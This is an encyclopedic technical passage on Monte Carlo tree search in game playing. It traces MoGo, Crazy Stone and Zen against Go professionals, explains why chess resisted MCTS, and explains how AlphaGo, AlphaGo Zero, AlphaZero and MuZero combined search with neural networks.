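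All of these additions encoded knowledge of Go. The playout rules and patterns did so directly, while RAVE relied on the assumption that a move keeps much of its value as stones appear elsewhere, which suits Go because its stones never move. Gelly and Silver state that the strongest programs used expert knowledge extensively. Adding more of it by hand eventually brought little improvement. MoGo's developers later tuned its starting estimates by hand, learned from expert games and repaired a known weakness in judging which groups were dead. With 100,000 playouts per move, the improved program won only 55% of 9×9 games and 53% of full-board games against the 2007 release.

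### Results against professionals

Before MCTS, the leading Go programs needed very large handicaps. According to computer-go.info, a website that lists matches between people and programs, they lost all nine of their prize games from 1998 to 2000 despite a nine-stone handicap. Their opponents were young trainee professionals in Taiwan, of about amateur 6-dan strength. From 2008, programs with tree search began to beat full professionals in handicap games on the 19×19 board, and the handicap fell quickly.

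| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 | program |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 | program |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | program |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 | program |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 | program |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 | program |
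| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | program |
| March 2013 | Zen | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | professional |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | program |
| March 2014 | Zen | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | professional |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 4 | program |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 3 | professional |

The early rows list first successes, and professionals won many other games at the same handicaps. In February 2009, the 9-dan professional Chun-Hsun Chou won three of four games in which MoGo had seven stones. Hardware also varied. MoGo's 2008 win used an 800-node supercomputer, while Crazy Stone ran on eight processor cores. In one loss in September 2008, MoGo spent moves 39 to 73 chasing stones in a ladder that could not work, the same kind of deep forced sequence that had troubled the first version of Crazy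 Stone.

The handicap fell from nine stones to four in less than four years, then stayed there. Crazy Stone won twice with four stones, both times by 2.5 points, according to CWI's *Densei matches*, a record of an annual series in Japan. In November 2015 DolBaram lost to the 7-dan professional Lian Xiao with four stones and with five, and won only with six.

Games without a handicap against amateurs suggest a rank of about 5 or 6 dan for the best programs. Zen had already reached 4 dan on the KGS Go server by early 2011, which put it in the top 5% of ranked players there. Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, although Zen won two of three games against another 6 dan that year. A dozen or so games under different time limits cannot establish the level exactly, but they provide no evidence that any program was close to a professional in an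 even game. Results improved again in 2016, after the AlphaGo paper appeared. Zen won with a handicap of three stones and later with two, but some of its matches that year ran on graphics processors, the chips used for neural networks, so its 2016 results are weak evidence about tree search alone.

How well Go programs played against professionals depended on the size of the board. At a 2011 event, a version of MoGo won all 20 of its 7×7 games against professionals and 9 of its 30 on the 9×9 board. Fuego had beaten a 9-dan professional in an even 9×9 game in 2009, but in November 2012 Zen still lost all six of its 9×9 games against three professionals.

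### Other games

MCTS also became the leading method in several other board games. Gelly and colleagues list Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, as well as Havannah, Amazons and Lines of Action. As in Go, stones in Hex stay where players put them, and Hex programs also used RAVE. In Amazons and Lines of Action, programmers could write a reasonable evaluation function, and programs often played better if they stopped each playout early and scored the position. In Go, this usually weakened play.

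General game playing is a purer test of search without expert knowledge. In its annual competition, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before play begins, so nobody can write patterns for that game in advance. MCTS programs came to dominate the competition, which supports the view that the basic algorithm is general, even though the strongest Go programs were specialised for Go.

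### Why chess resisted

In chess the method failed. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) traced much of the failure to "shallow traps". A player falls into a trap by making a move that lets the opponent force a win. The trap's level is the number of turns the win takes, counting both sides. A level-5 trap needs three moves from the opponent and two replies, and a minimax search six turns deep, counting the move into the trap, always finds it.

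Such traps are common in chess. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions after 47 turns contained a trap at level 5 or below. Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT about as many positions to examine as minimax needed and compared the values it gave to the best move and the trap move. The scale runs from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win, so every trap move should score −1.

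| Trap level | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

Each row comes from a single position, but a second experiment had similar results. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT in the trap, so every playout passed through it, and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT's value for the level-3 trap soon fell to −1. For the level-5 and level-7 traps it generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 win. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its effort on positions deeper than the winning line.

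The shape of the game tree explains this. A forced checkmate is one narrow path among many ordinary continuations, and it barely changes the average until the search has concentrated on that path. Minimax checks every line to a fixed depth, so one winning line is enough to change its value. Chess can end suddenly because the game depends on a single piece, the king. Go depends on territory across the whole board, so one line very rarely ends the game within a few moves while its neighbours go on for dozens more. Go has local tactical traps too, such as ladders, but a player who loses a fight usually loses part of the board, not the whole game.

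Poor evaluation cannot fully explain UCT's weakness in chess. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman first removed all chess knowledge from both UCT and minimax, scoring unfinished positions with one random playout. UCT then scored 74% against a two-level minimax search and 96% against a six-level one, with both methods examining about the same number of positions. Next they replaced UCT's playouts with the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess. With 1,000 iterations, this version scored 96.5% against the playout version with 10,000. Yet even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a two-level minimax search using the same evaluation, which examines roughly 1,000 positions.

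The researchers also defined soft traps, moves after which the opponent can force a large advantage but not a win. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, they found at least one position where an eight-level and a two-level search disagreed sharply about the value of the best move. In Mancala, a game of moving seeds between pits, however, Ramanujan and Selman found that Monte Carlo tree search and minimax both play well (*Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*). Monte Carlo tree search later succeeded in chess with AlphaZero, which used neural networks to evaluate positions.

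### Search rules written by a language model

Researchers have adjusted the selection and averaging rules of MCTS by hand since 2006. In September 2026, Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated this work in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly edits a program, a computer tests each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further edits.

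The team split each program into two parts. One was a search rule, which had to work unchanged in every game and determined how to choose moves in the tree, pass results back up and make the final choice. The other was knowledge of a single game, such as a formula for scoring its positions, which the model wrote from the game's rules. Without this split, a mediocre search rule could look good because it came with a good formula. Each new search rule therefore competed with PUCT, AlphaGo's version of the selection rule, with both using the same game knowledge. The system evolved its search rules on 50 games in five independent runs.

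The researchers then compared the results with 15 established versions of MCTS, which they had tuned on the same 50 games, at 50 milliseconds per move. Each percentage is the share of games in which the new rules ranked above the older version, averaged over the five runs, rather than the share of matches won.

| Test set | Number of games | Ranked above UCT | Ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
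| Games used in training | 50 | 61.5% | 65.2% |
| Unseen games designed by people | 19 | 59.7% | 62.2% |
| Unseen games generated by computer | 360 | 59.1% | 70.4% |
| Games with trained neural networks | 17 | 54.2% | 52.9% |

The main result is that the advantage carried over to unseen games, but it was modest. Against the closest competitor in each set, the new rules ranked higher in only 52% to 59% of games. With neural networks supplying the evaluations, they showed no clear advantage over PUCT, since the margin of error around their 52.9% result easily includes 50%.

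The rules refine known formulas. The most consistent one multiplies the exploration bonus by 1 + 0.05 × ln(number of legal moves), which raises it by about 12% with 10 legal moves and 28% with 250. It raises the bonus by a further 25% in games with hidden information. When Li and colleagues removed its components one at a time, no component helped in every set of games.

The new rules narrowed the old gap in poker but did not close it. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game, they were less exploitable after 100 simulations than PUCT was after 1,000. But the evolved method for guessing the opponent's hidden cards increased exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21, because an opponent can take advantage of a program that expects certain hands.

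A neural network wrote the programs, but the finished programs contain none, except in the fourth test set. Across ten classic games, they lost nearly every match against specialist programs at medium and full strength. Against the weakest settings of those programs, they scored 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in 9×9 Go and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that search improves any evaluation it is given but cannot make up for the lack of one.

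## How AlphaGo and its successors used tree search

AlphaGo used the tree search of earlier Go programs with better information about each position. Google DeepMind replaced the patterns that had suggested moves with a policy network, which outputs a probability for every legal move, and added a value network, which estimates who will win. AlphaGo still ran playouts, but it did not use RAVE, a shortcut that gave MoGo much of its strength. Silver and colleagues found that RAVE brought no benefit once a policy network suggested the moves.

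### One simulation, from root to leaf

A simulation moves down the stored tree as in UCT, but at each position it takes the move with the highest score under the PUCT rule, which AlphaGo's designers adapted from a 2011 paper by Christopher Rosin:

```
score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)
```

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). P is the prior probability that the policy network gave the move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5 for the match against Fan Hui.

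In the UCT example, a position had 100 visits, and move A had won 36 of 60 playouts, B 15 of 30 and C 4 of 10. On AlphaGo's scale, these win rates become average values of +0.2, 0 and −0.2. Suppose the policy network gives the three moves priors of 68%, 30% and 2%.

| Move | Visits | Q | Prior | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +0.20 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| B | 30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
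| C | 10 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.11 |

UCT with its standard constant sent the next playout to C because C had the fewest visits, whereas PUCT sends it to A. If the network had given C 30% and B 2%, C's bonus would be 1.36 and PUCT would send the next simulation to C.

UCT also tries every legal move once before it compares them, which takes about 250 playouts at a typical Go position. PUCT can leave a move untried for a long time. An untried move has a bonus of c × P × √N. With c = 5, after 10,000 visits to the position, the bonus is 0.5 for a move with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 0.05 for a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000. A move with a prior ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many visits to the position to reach the same bonus.

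When the simulation reaches the edge of the stored tree, AlphaGo estimates the value of that position, the leaf, in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v between −1 and +1. AlphaGo also plays one fast playout to the end of the game, and the rules give a result z of +1 or −1. The leaf's value is a mixture of the two:

```
leaf value = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z,   with λ = 0.5
```

If the value network gives +0.30, the leaf's value is −0.35 when the playout ends in a loss and +0.65 when it ends in a win. A single leaf value is therefore very noisy, but the averages higher in the tree smooth out the noise.

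AlphaGo's playouts chose moves with a small pattern-based formula instead of a neural network. The formula took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, and predicted the moves of strong human players 24% of the time. Silver and colleagues argue that the value network and the playouts complement each other. The value network approximates the result of games between strong players that are far too slow to use in playouts, while a playout gives the exact result of a game between weak ones. When AlphaGo weighted the two estimates equally, it won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

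AlphaGo then backs up the leaf's value along the path, as UCT does with a playout's result. It adds a new position to the tree only after visiting it more than about 40 times, because running the policy network on every leaf would take too long. Until the network's output arrives, AlphaGo uses temporary priors from a faster pattern formula.

AlphaGo ran forty search threads at once on a single machine. To stop them from following the same path, it temporarily recorded three extra losses for each move a thread was exploring, and removed them when the playout ended. When time ran out, it played the most-visited move, but searched for longer first if another move had a higher average value.

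### How DeepMind trained the networks

The policy network had 13 convolutional layers, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the layer below and the same weights apply across the whole board. Its input was a stack of 48 grids describing the position. Most came straight from the rules, such as the colour of each stone and the number of empty points next to its group. One came from a small tactical search and marked whether a ladder would succeed at each point, so AlphaGo received as input the outcome of the kind of deep sequence that had defeated MoGo and Crazy Stone.

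DeepMind trained this network for about three weeks on 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on the KGS server. The most accurate version predicted the human move in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. But that version took 55 milliseconds because it averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The extra accuracy did not make up for the lost speed in a timed search, and AlphaGo using this version won only 5% of its games against AlphaGo using a network that was 55.4% accurate and took 5 milliseconds.

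A second policy network began as a copy of the first and improved by reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of its own actions. It played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. The new network beat the first, which was trained on human games, in more than 80% of games when neither used search.

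The value network learned to predict the winner from a board position. DeepMind first trained it on every position from complete human games, and it memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result, so the data contained far fewer independent examples than positions. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The error became 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions, suggesting that the network now judged both almost equally well.

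AlphaGo used the self-play policy network only to generate games for training the value network. The human-trained network supplied the priors for the search, although it was the weaker player. Speed cannot explain the choice, because both networks had the same structure and ran at the same speed. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. This would matter under the PUCT rule, because a network that puts nearly all its probability on one move gives the alternatives almost no bonus, so the search has few candidates to examine. This explanation is a conjecture, because Silver and colleagues reported only that the human-trained network worked better in the search. For judging positions, however, a value network trained on the self-play network's games did better than one based on the human-trained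 network.

### The matches of 2015 and 2016

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against five other Go programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen, with 5 seconds per move. On one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics processors, it won 494 of 495 games. When its opponents started with four handicap stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. A version spread over 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors won 77% of its games against the single-machine version and every game against the other programs.

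The larger version played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, from 5 to 9 October 2015. They played five formal games, with an hour plus extra time for each player, and five informal games with no more than 30 seconds per move. Fan Hui won two of the informal games. The two sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match, but the informal ones show that a professional of modest rank could still beat AlphaGo.

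In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. It ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the changes since October. The networks were larger, and the value network learned from games that AlphaGo had played using search. DeepMind repeated this process several times.

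Lee won the fourth game after his 78th move, an unexpected wedge in the centre of the board. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote during the match that AlphaGo's value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. DeepMind later put the policy network's probability for Lee's move at about 1 in 10,000. Such a low prior could explain why the search explored the move little beforehand, but not why the estimate stayed high for the next eight moves, with the stone already on the board. AlphaGo's evaluation of the position must therefore have been wrong as well. The paper that describes this version does not analyse the loss.

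### AlphaGo Zero: the search as a teacher

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games and no playouts. A single network replaced the policy and value networks. It takes the last eight board positions and the colour to play, and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. The search follows the PUCT rule as before, but evaluates each leaf once with the network, adds it to the tree immediately and backs up the network's estimate. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search instead backs up the result under the rules.

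The larger change was in the training. AlphaGo's networks learned first and the search then used them. In AlphaGo Zero, the search produced the examples from which the network learned:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations before every move.
2. For each position, the program records the share of visits that each move received, written π. When the game ends, it also records the winner, z.
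3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities, p, come closer to π and its estimate, v, comes closer to z.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The quantity that training reduces is

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a) + c × (sum of the squared weights)
```

where the sum in the middle runs over all moves a. The left-hand term is zero when the network predicts the winner exactly. The middle term is smallest when the probabilities equal the visit shares. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising.

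Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search finds that the second move is better and divides its 1,600 simulations into 320, 1,200 and 80. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards 20%, 75% and 5%, the proportions of simulations each move received. The next time a similar position arises, the search starts with the better move ranked first, uses its simulations to look further ahead, and may find another correction for the network to learn.

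The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it combines evaluations from many positions further ahead. The rules alone determine the final result z, which keeps training tied to the real game. The visit shares are also more informative than the signal that trained AlphaGo's self-play network, which was a single result for each whole game. A loss made all of the loser's moves less probable, including the good ones, whereas AlphaGo Zero gets a separate correction for each position. Visit shares also leave some probability on alternative moves, which may be why a self-trained network could now guide the search well.

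Self-play needs some variety, or the program would keep repeating the same games. For the first 30 moves of each game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that the search would occasionally try a move the network had rated as unlikely.

After three days of training on 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, under the conditions of the Seoul match, against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games produced a stronger version. DeepMind rated all its versions of AlphaGo in one tournament at 5 seconds per move.

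| Version | Known for | Hardware in the tournament | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | learned without human games | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee came partly from its network design as well as its new training method. When DeepMind trained four network designs on the same games, a residual design, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output, gained more than 600 Elo points over AlphaGo Lee's design. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master is a fairer test of the value of human knowledge, because Master had the same architecture and training method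 as Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs and playouts.

Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network only to imitate strong amateurs. It predicted 54% of professional moves, compared with 49% for the self-trained network, but the self-trained network became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer new variations. It mastered ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

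### AlphaZero: the same method in chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network unusually well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and a rotated position is worth the same as the original. Chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board, have neither property. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which no longer used rotated positions, allowed for draws and updated one network continuously instead of testing each new version. It used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise, which depended on the usual number of legal moves.

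DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 to train. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. Each trained program then played 100 games on four TPUs at one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
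| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish ran on 64 threads and examined 70 million positions a second. It had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched, or about 14 bytes for each position it examined in one second of a one-minute search. The match may therefore have understated Stockfish's strength, though AlphaZero did not lose a game.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining only 80,000 positions a second, almost 900 times fewer. The result was surprising because MCTS had previously done badly in chess. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helped because a neural network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Minimax passes the largest such error up to the root, while averaging lets errors in different directions cancel. The priors probably helped too, since a policy network that gives a forcing move a high probability directs the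 search to the narrow line that UCT was slow to find. Neither explanation shows that averaging is necessary, and Stockfish kept alpha-beta search when it added a small neural network to its evaluation in 2020.

Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. Its generality was limited because it needed the exact rules of each game to work out the position after each simulated move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game.

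### MuZero: search without the rules

MuZero removes that requirement by learning a model of the game and searching inside the model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the neural network into three functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the board or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
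- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any points scored.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

MuZero's search tree has the same form as AlphaZero's, but each node holds a hidden state instead of a board position. The program looks one move ahead by applying the dynamics function instead of the rules of the game. It selects moves with PUCT, using a value of c that grows slowly, from about 1.3 after 800 visits to about 3.1 after 100,000.

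In training, MuZero takes a position from a past game, applies the dynamics function to the next five moves actually played, and adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted moves, values and points match what the search and the game produced. The hidden state therefore doesn't have to resemble the board; it only has to keep the information that helps with these predictions. Inside the tree, MuZero doesn't check whether a move is legal or whether the game has ended. It learns to give near-zero probability to moves that never occur, and to predict an unchanging value after the end of a game. It still receives the list of legal moves at the root, and it needs the real game to play in and to supply the results.

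MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with less computation per position. On 57 Atari video games, where the best earlier methods did not look ahead, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for the previous best system, and it beat that system in 42 of the games. In Go, the learned model remained reliable when the program searched for up to 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations, probably because the model was less accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues say their method does not directly address games of imperfect information, such as poker.

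They also tested how much the search-based training targets help the program learn. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they kept the network size and the amount of training the same but replaced those targets with Q-learning, a standard method that learns from rewards and the network's own later predictions. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In a separate test, a program that used only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, still learned to play well, although more simulations gave clearly better results. One Atari game is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but the Q-learning comparison isolates the effect of the training target better than AlphaGo Zero's matches do.

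### Is it still Monte Carlo?

In a tutorial on the method, Fu credits Coulom with the name "Monte Carlo tree search". The name described Coulom's program literally, since Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by random sampling and his program sampled random games. AlphaGo also sampled random games, alongside its value network. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero do not, and their selection rule always takes the move with the highest score, without any randomness.

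The search still has a little randomness. AlphaGo Zero randomly rotated or reflected each position before evaluating it, but AlphaZero did not. The noise at the root and the random choice of moves are used only in training, and in matches AlphaZero plays the most-visited move. Parallel threads may also finish in a different order from one run to the next. With a single thread, a fixed network and a fixed number of simulations, AlphaZero's search would return the same move every time.

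Some people therefore say that this search is not Monte Carlo at all. DeepMind's papers use "MCTS" more broadly, for any search that grows a tree unevenly, averages the evaluations below each position and chooses moves by visit counts. The AlphaGo Zero paper says that the program runs no Monte Carlo rollouts but still calls its search Monte Carlo tree search. Both sides agree on what the algorithm does, but the name can mislead people about how much credit the search deserves. MoGo evaluated positions by sampling games, whereas AlphaZero evaluates them with a neural network, and "MCTS" refers only to the procedure that decides which positions to examine.

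### Search as regularised policy optimisation

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, describe the same search without any reference to sampling. Policy optimisation means adjusting a set of move probabilities to raise the expected result. Regularised policy optimisation adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting probabilities, which guards against overreacting to unreliable estimates. In AlphaZero's case the starting probabilities are the network's priors, and the problem is to choose new probabilities y that maximise

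```
Σ y(a) × Q(a)  −  λ × KL(P, y),    λ = c × √N / (N + number of moves)
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from the priors P and is zero when they are equal. Here λ is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ in AlphaGo's leaf evaluation. This λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the priors dominate at first but the search results come to dominate as visits accumulate.

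The problem has an exact solution, in which each move's probability is λ × P / (α − Q), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Grill and colleagues proved that PUCT always picks a move whose share of the visits is no higher than its probability in this solution. The visit shares therefore follow the solution. If the solution stayed fixed, the largest gap between a move's visit share and its probability would shrink in proportion to 1/N.

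In the PUCT example above, λ is about 0.49 and the exact solution is about 76% for A, 23% for B and 1% for C. The visits so far are 60, 30 and 10. A has less than its share, so the next simulation goes to A. The PUCT scores also gave this result. UCT solves a similar problem with a different penalty.

This account also explains why the search is weaker with few simulations. Visit counts are whole numbers, so a small number of simulations approximates the solution only coarsely, and after finding a promising line of play the search needs many more visits to change the counts much. Grill and colleagues modified a scaled-down MuZero to use the exact solution when searching, when choosing moves and as the training target. On Ms. Pac-Man, the new version did much better than the original with five simulations per move, but the two reached similar levels from about 24. At five simulations most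 of the gain came from the better training target, and at 50 it came mainly from the change to the search.

Grill and colleagues ran these experiments on Atari games and simulated control tasks, not on Go or chess. Their modified search samples moves inside the tree from the exact solution, so it is closer to a literal Monte Carlo method than AlphaZero's search is. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) continues this line of work to make the search faster.

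## How much playing strength comes from search and how much from the networks

The programs that followed AlphaGo use tree search both to choose moves during play and to produce the network's training examples. A network tested without search has still learned from millions of earlier searches, so the test measures only part of what search contributes.

### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between seven versions of AlphaGo, each with 5 seconds per move on the same machine. Versions without the policy network took their prior probabilities from the fast pattern formula that AlphaGo normally used as a temporary substitute.

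| Source of move probabilities | Evaluation of positions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| policy network | value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| policy network | playouts | 2,416 |
| policy network | value network | 2,177 |
| pattern formula | value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| pattern formula | value network | 1,655 |
| policy network | none (no search) | 1,517 |
| pattern formula | playouts | 1,457 |

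On the same scale Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929, Zen 1,888 and Pachi 1,298.

AlphaGo's search without neural networks and its policy network without search were about equally strong, and both were weaker than the Go program Crazy Stone. Combining them with the value network produced a player about 1,400 Elo points stronger than either. Dividing AlphaGo's strength into a share for search and a share for the networks therefore makes little sense, because the gain from each depended on the other.

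Removing the playouts lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by 713 points, compared with 474 for removing the value network. This is surprising because playouts were the older and cruder method. AlphaGo Zero later did not use playouts, so they were probably compensating for weaknesses in the 2015 value network.

The networks alone played at the level of Pachi, but the paper's abstract states more broadly that they matched the best tree search programs of the time. Without any lookahead, the policy network improved through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The strongest commercial programs were about four amateur ranks above Pachi, and the policy network trained on human games won only 8% of its games against one of them, Crazy Stone.

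With its networks in place, AlphaGo played better when more hardware let it search more, but the gains shrank as hardware was added. At 2 seconds per move, its rating was 2,181 on one graphics processor, 2,738 on two, 2,890 on eight and 3,168 with the search spread over 280. The second processor added 557 points, while the increase from eight to 280 added 278.

### AlphaGo Zero without lookahead

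AlphaGo Zero's network was much stronger. Silver and colleagues tested a player that always chose the move to which the network gave the highest probability. It reached 3,055 Elo, against 5,185 for the full program with 5 seconds per move. The usual Elo formula turns a gap between two ratings into an expected result:

```
expected score of the weaker player = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))
```

AlphaGo Zero's network alone is rated 2,130 Elo points below the network with search, so by the Elo formula it would win about one game in 211,000. This figure is best read as "almost never", because nobody has played that many games and the formula can be badly wrong for players of different kinds. In the 2016 tournament, the version that searched with the value network and playouts was rated 560 points above the policy network without search. At that gap the formula predicts that the policy network would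 win about 4% of the games between them, but it won 48%.

In the same tournament, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 and ran on 176 graphics processors. That gap corresponds to winning about 37% of games against the older version. In two years, training had produced a network that played almost as well with a single evaluation per move as the earlier program had with a large search. Adding search to the new network raised its rating by another 2,130 points.

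### Search in training and search in play

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the uses of search in MuZero, which searches inside a learned model of the game. MuZero uses search to produce the move probabilities that its network learns to imitate, to choose moves in the training games, and to choose moves in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero with different combinations of these uses on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated control problems. They scored each version on a scale where 0 is the level of an untrained network and 100 is the level of the full program.

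| Where the program used tree search | Median over eight tasks | 9×9 Go |
|---|---|---|
| Learning targets only | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Both, but not in the final test | 90.3 | 55.5 |
| Everywhere (full MuZero) | 100 | 100 |

A baseline that looked only one step ahead to compute its learning targets had a median of 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore came from its use in training, and switching it off in the final test reduced performance only slightly in most tasks, but not in Go. The full program won 72% of its 9×9 games against Pachi running 10,000 simulations per move, while the same kind of program without search at play time won 40%. Performance dropped even more on one of the control problems, in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upright.

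When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps, the networks still learned to play reasonably well, even in Go, though deeper trees clearly helped there. More search at test time did not always help. With 625 simulations per move, compared with 50 or fewer in training for most tasks, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate over long sequences. Replacing the learned model with the environment's real rules raised the median by only about 2 points.

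Another experiment replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which looks at every move to the same depth and ignores the policy network's probabilities. Performance fell sharply, even when the program used the real rules. Sokoban has five possible actions per turn, so five steps of this search try each action and choose the one with the best value. This performed much worse than following the policy network without any search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates are least reliable for moves to which the policy network gives low probability, since training rarely visits the positions that follow. MCTS avoids most of those positions because it uses the policy network's probabilities to choose which moves to explore, so it depends on the network even when it improves on the network's choices.

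### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search during play. He used the board game Hex because its size is easy to vary and a program called MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots and rated them by playing them against each other.

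Strength grew smoothly with training, and in the range between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. A program trained with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. Jones then took snapshots of the networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training, a network needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength. For example, if a network needs to search 450 positions per move to reach a certain strength, one with ten times the training needs about 30, and one with a hundred times the training needs about 2.

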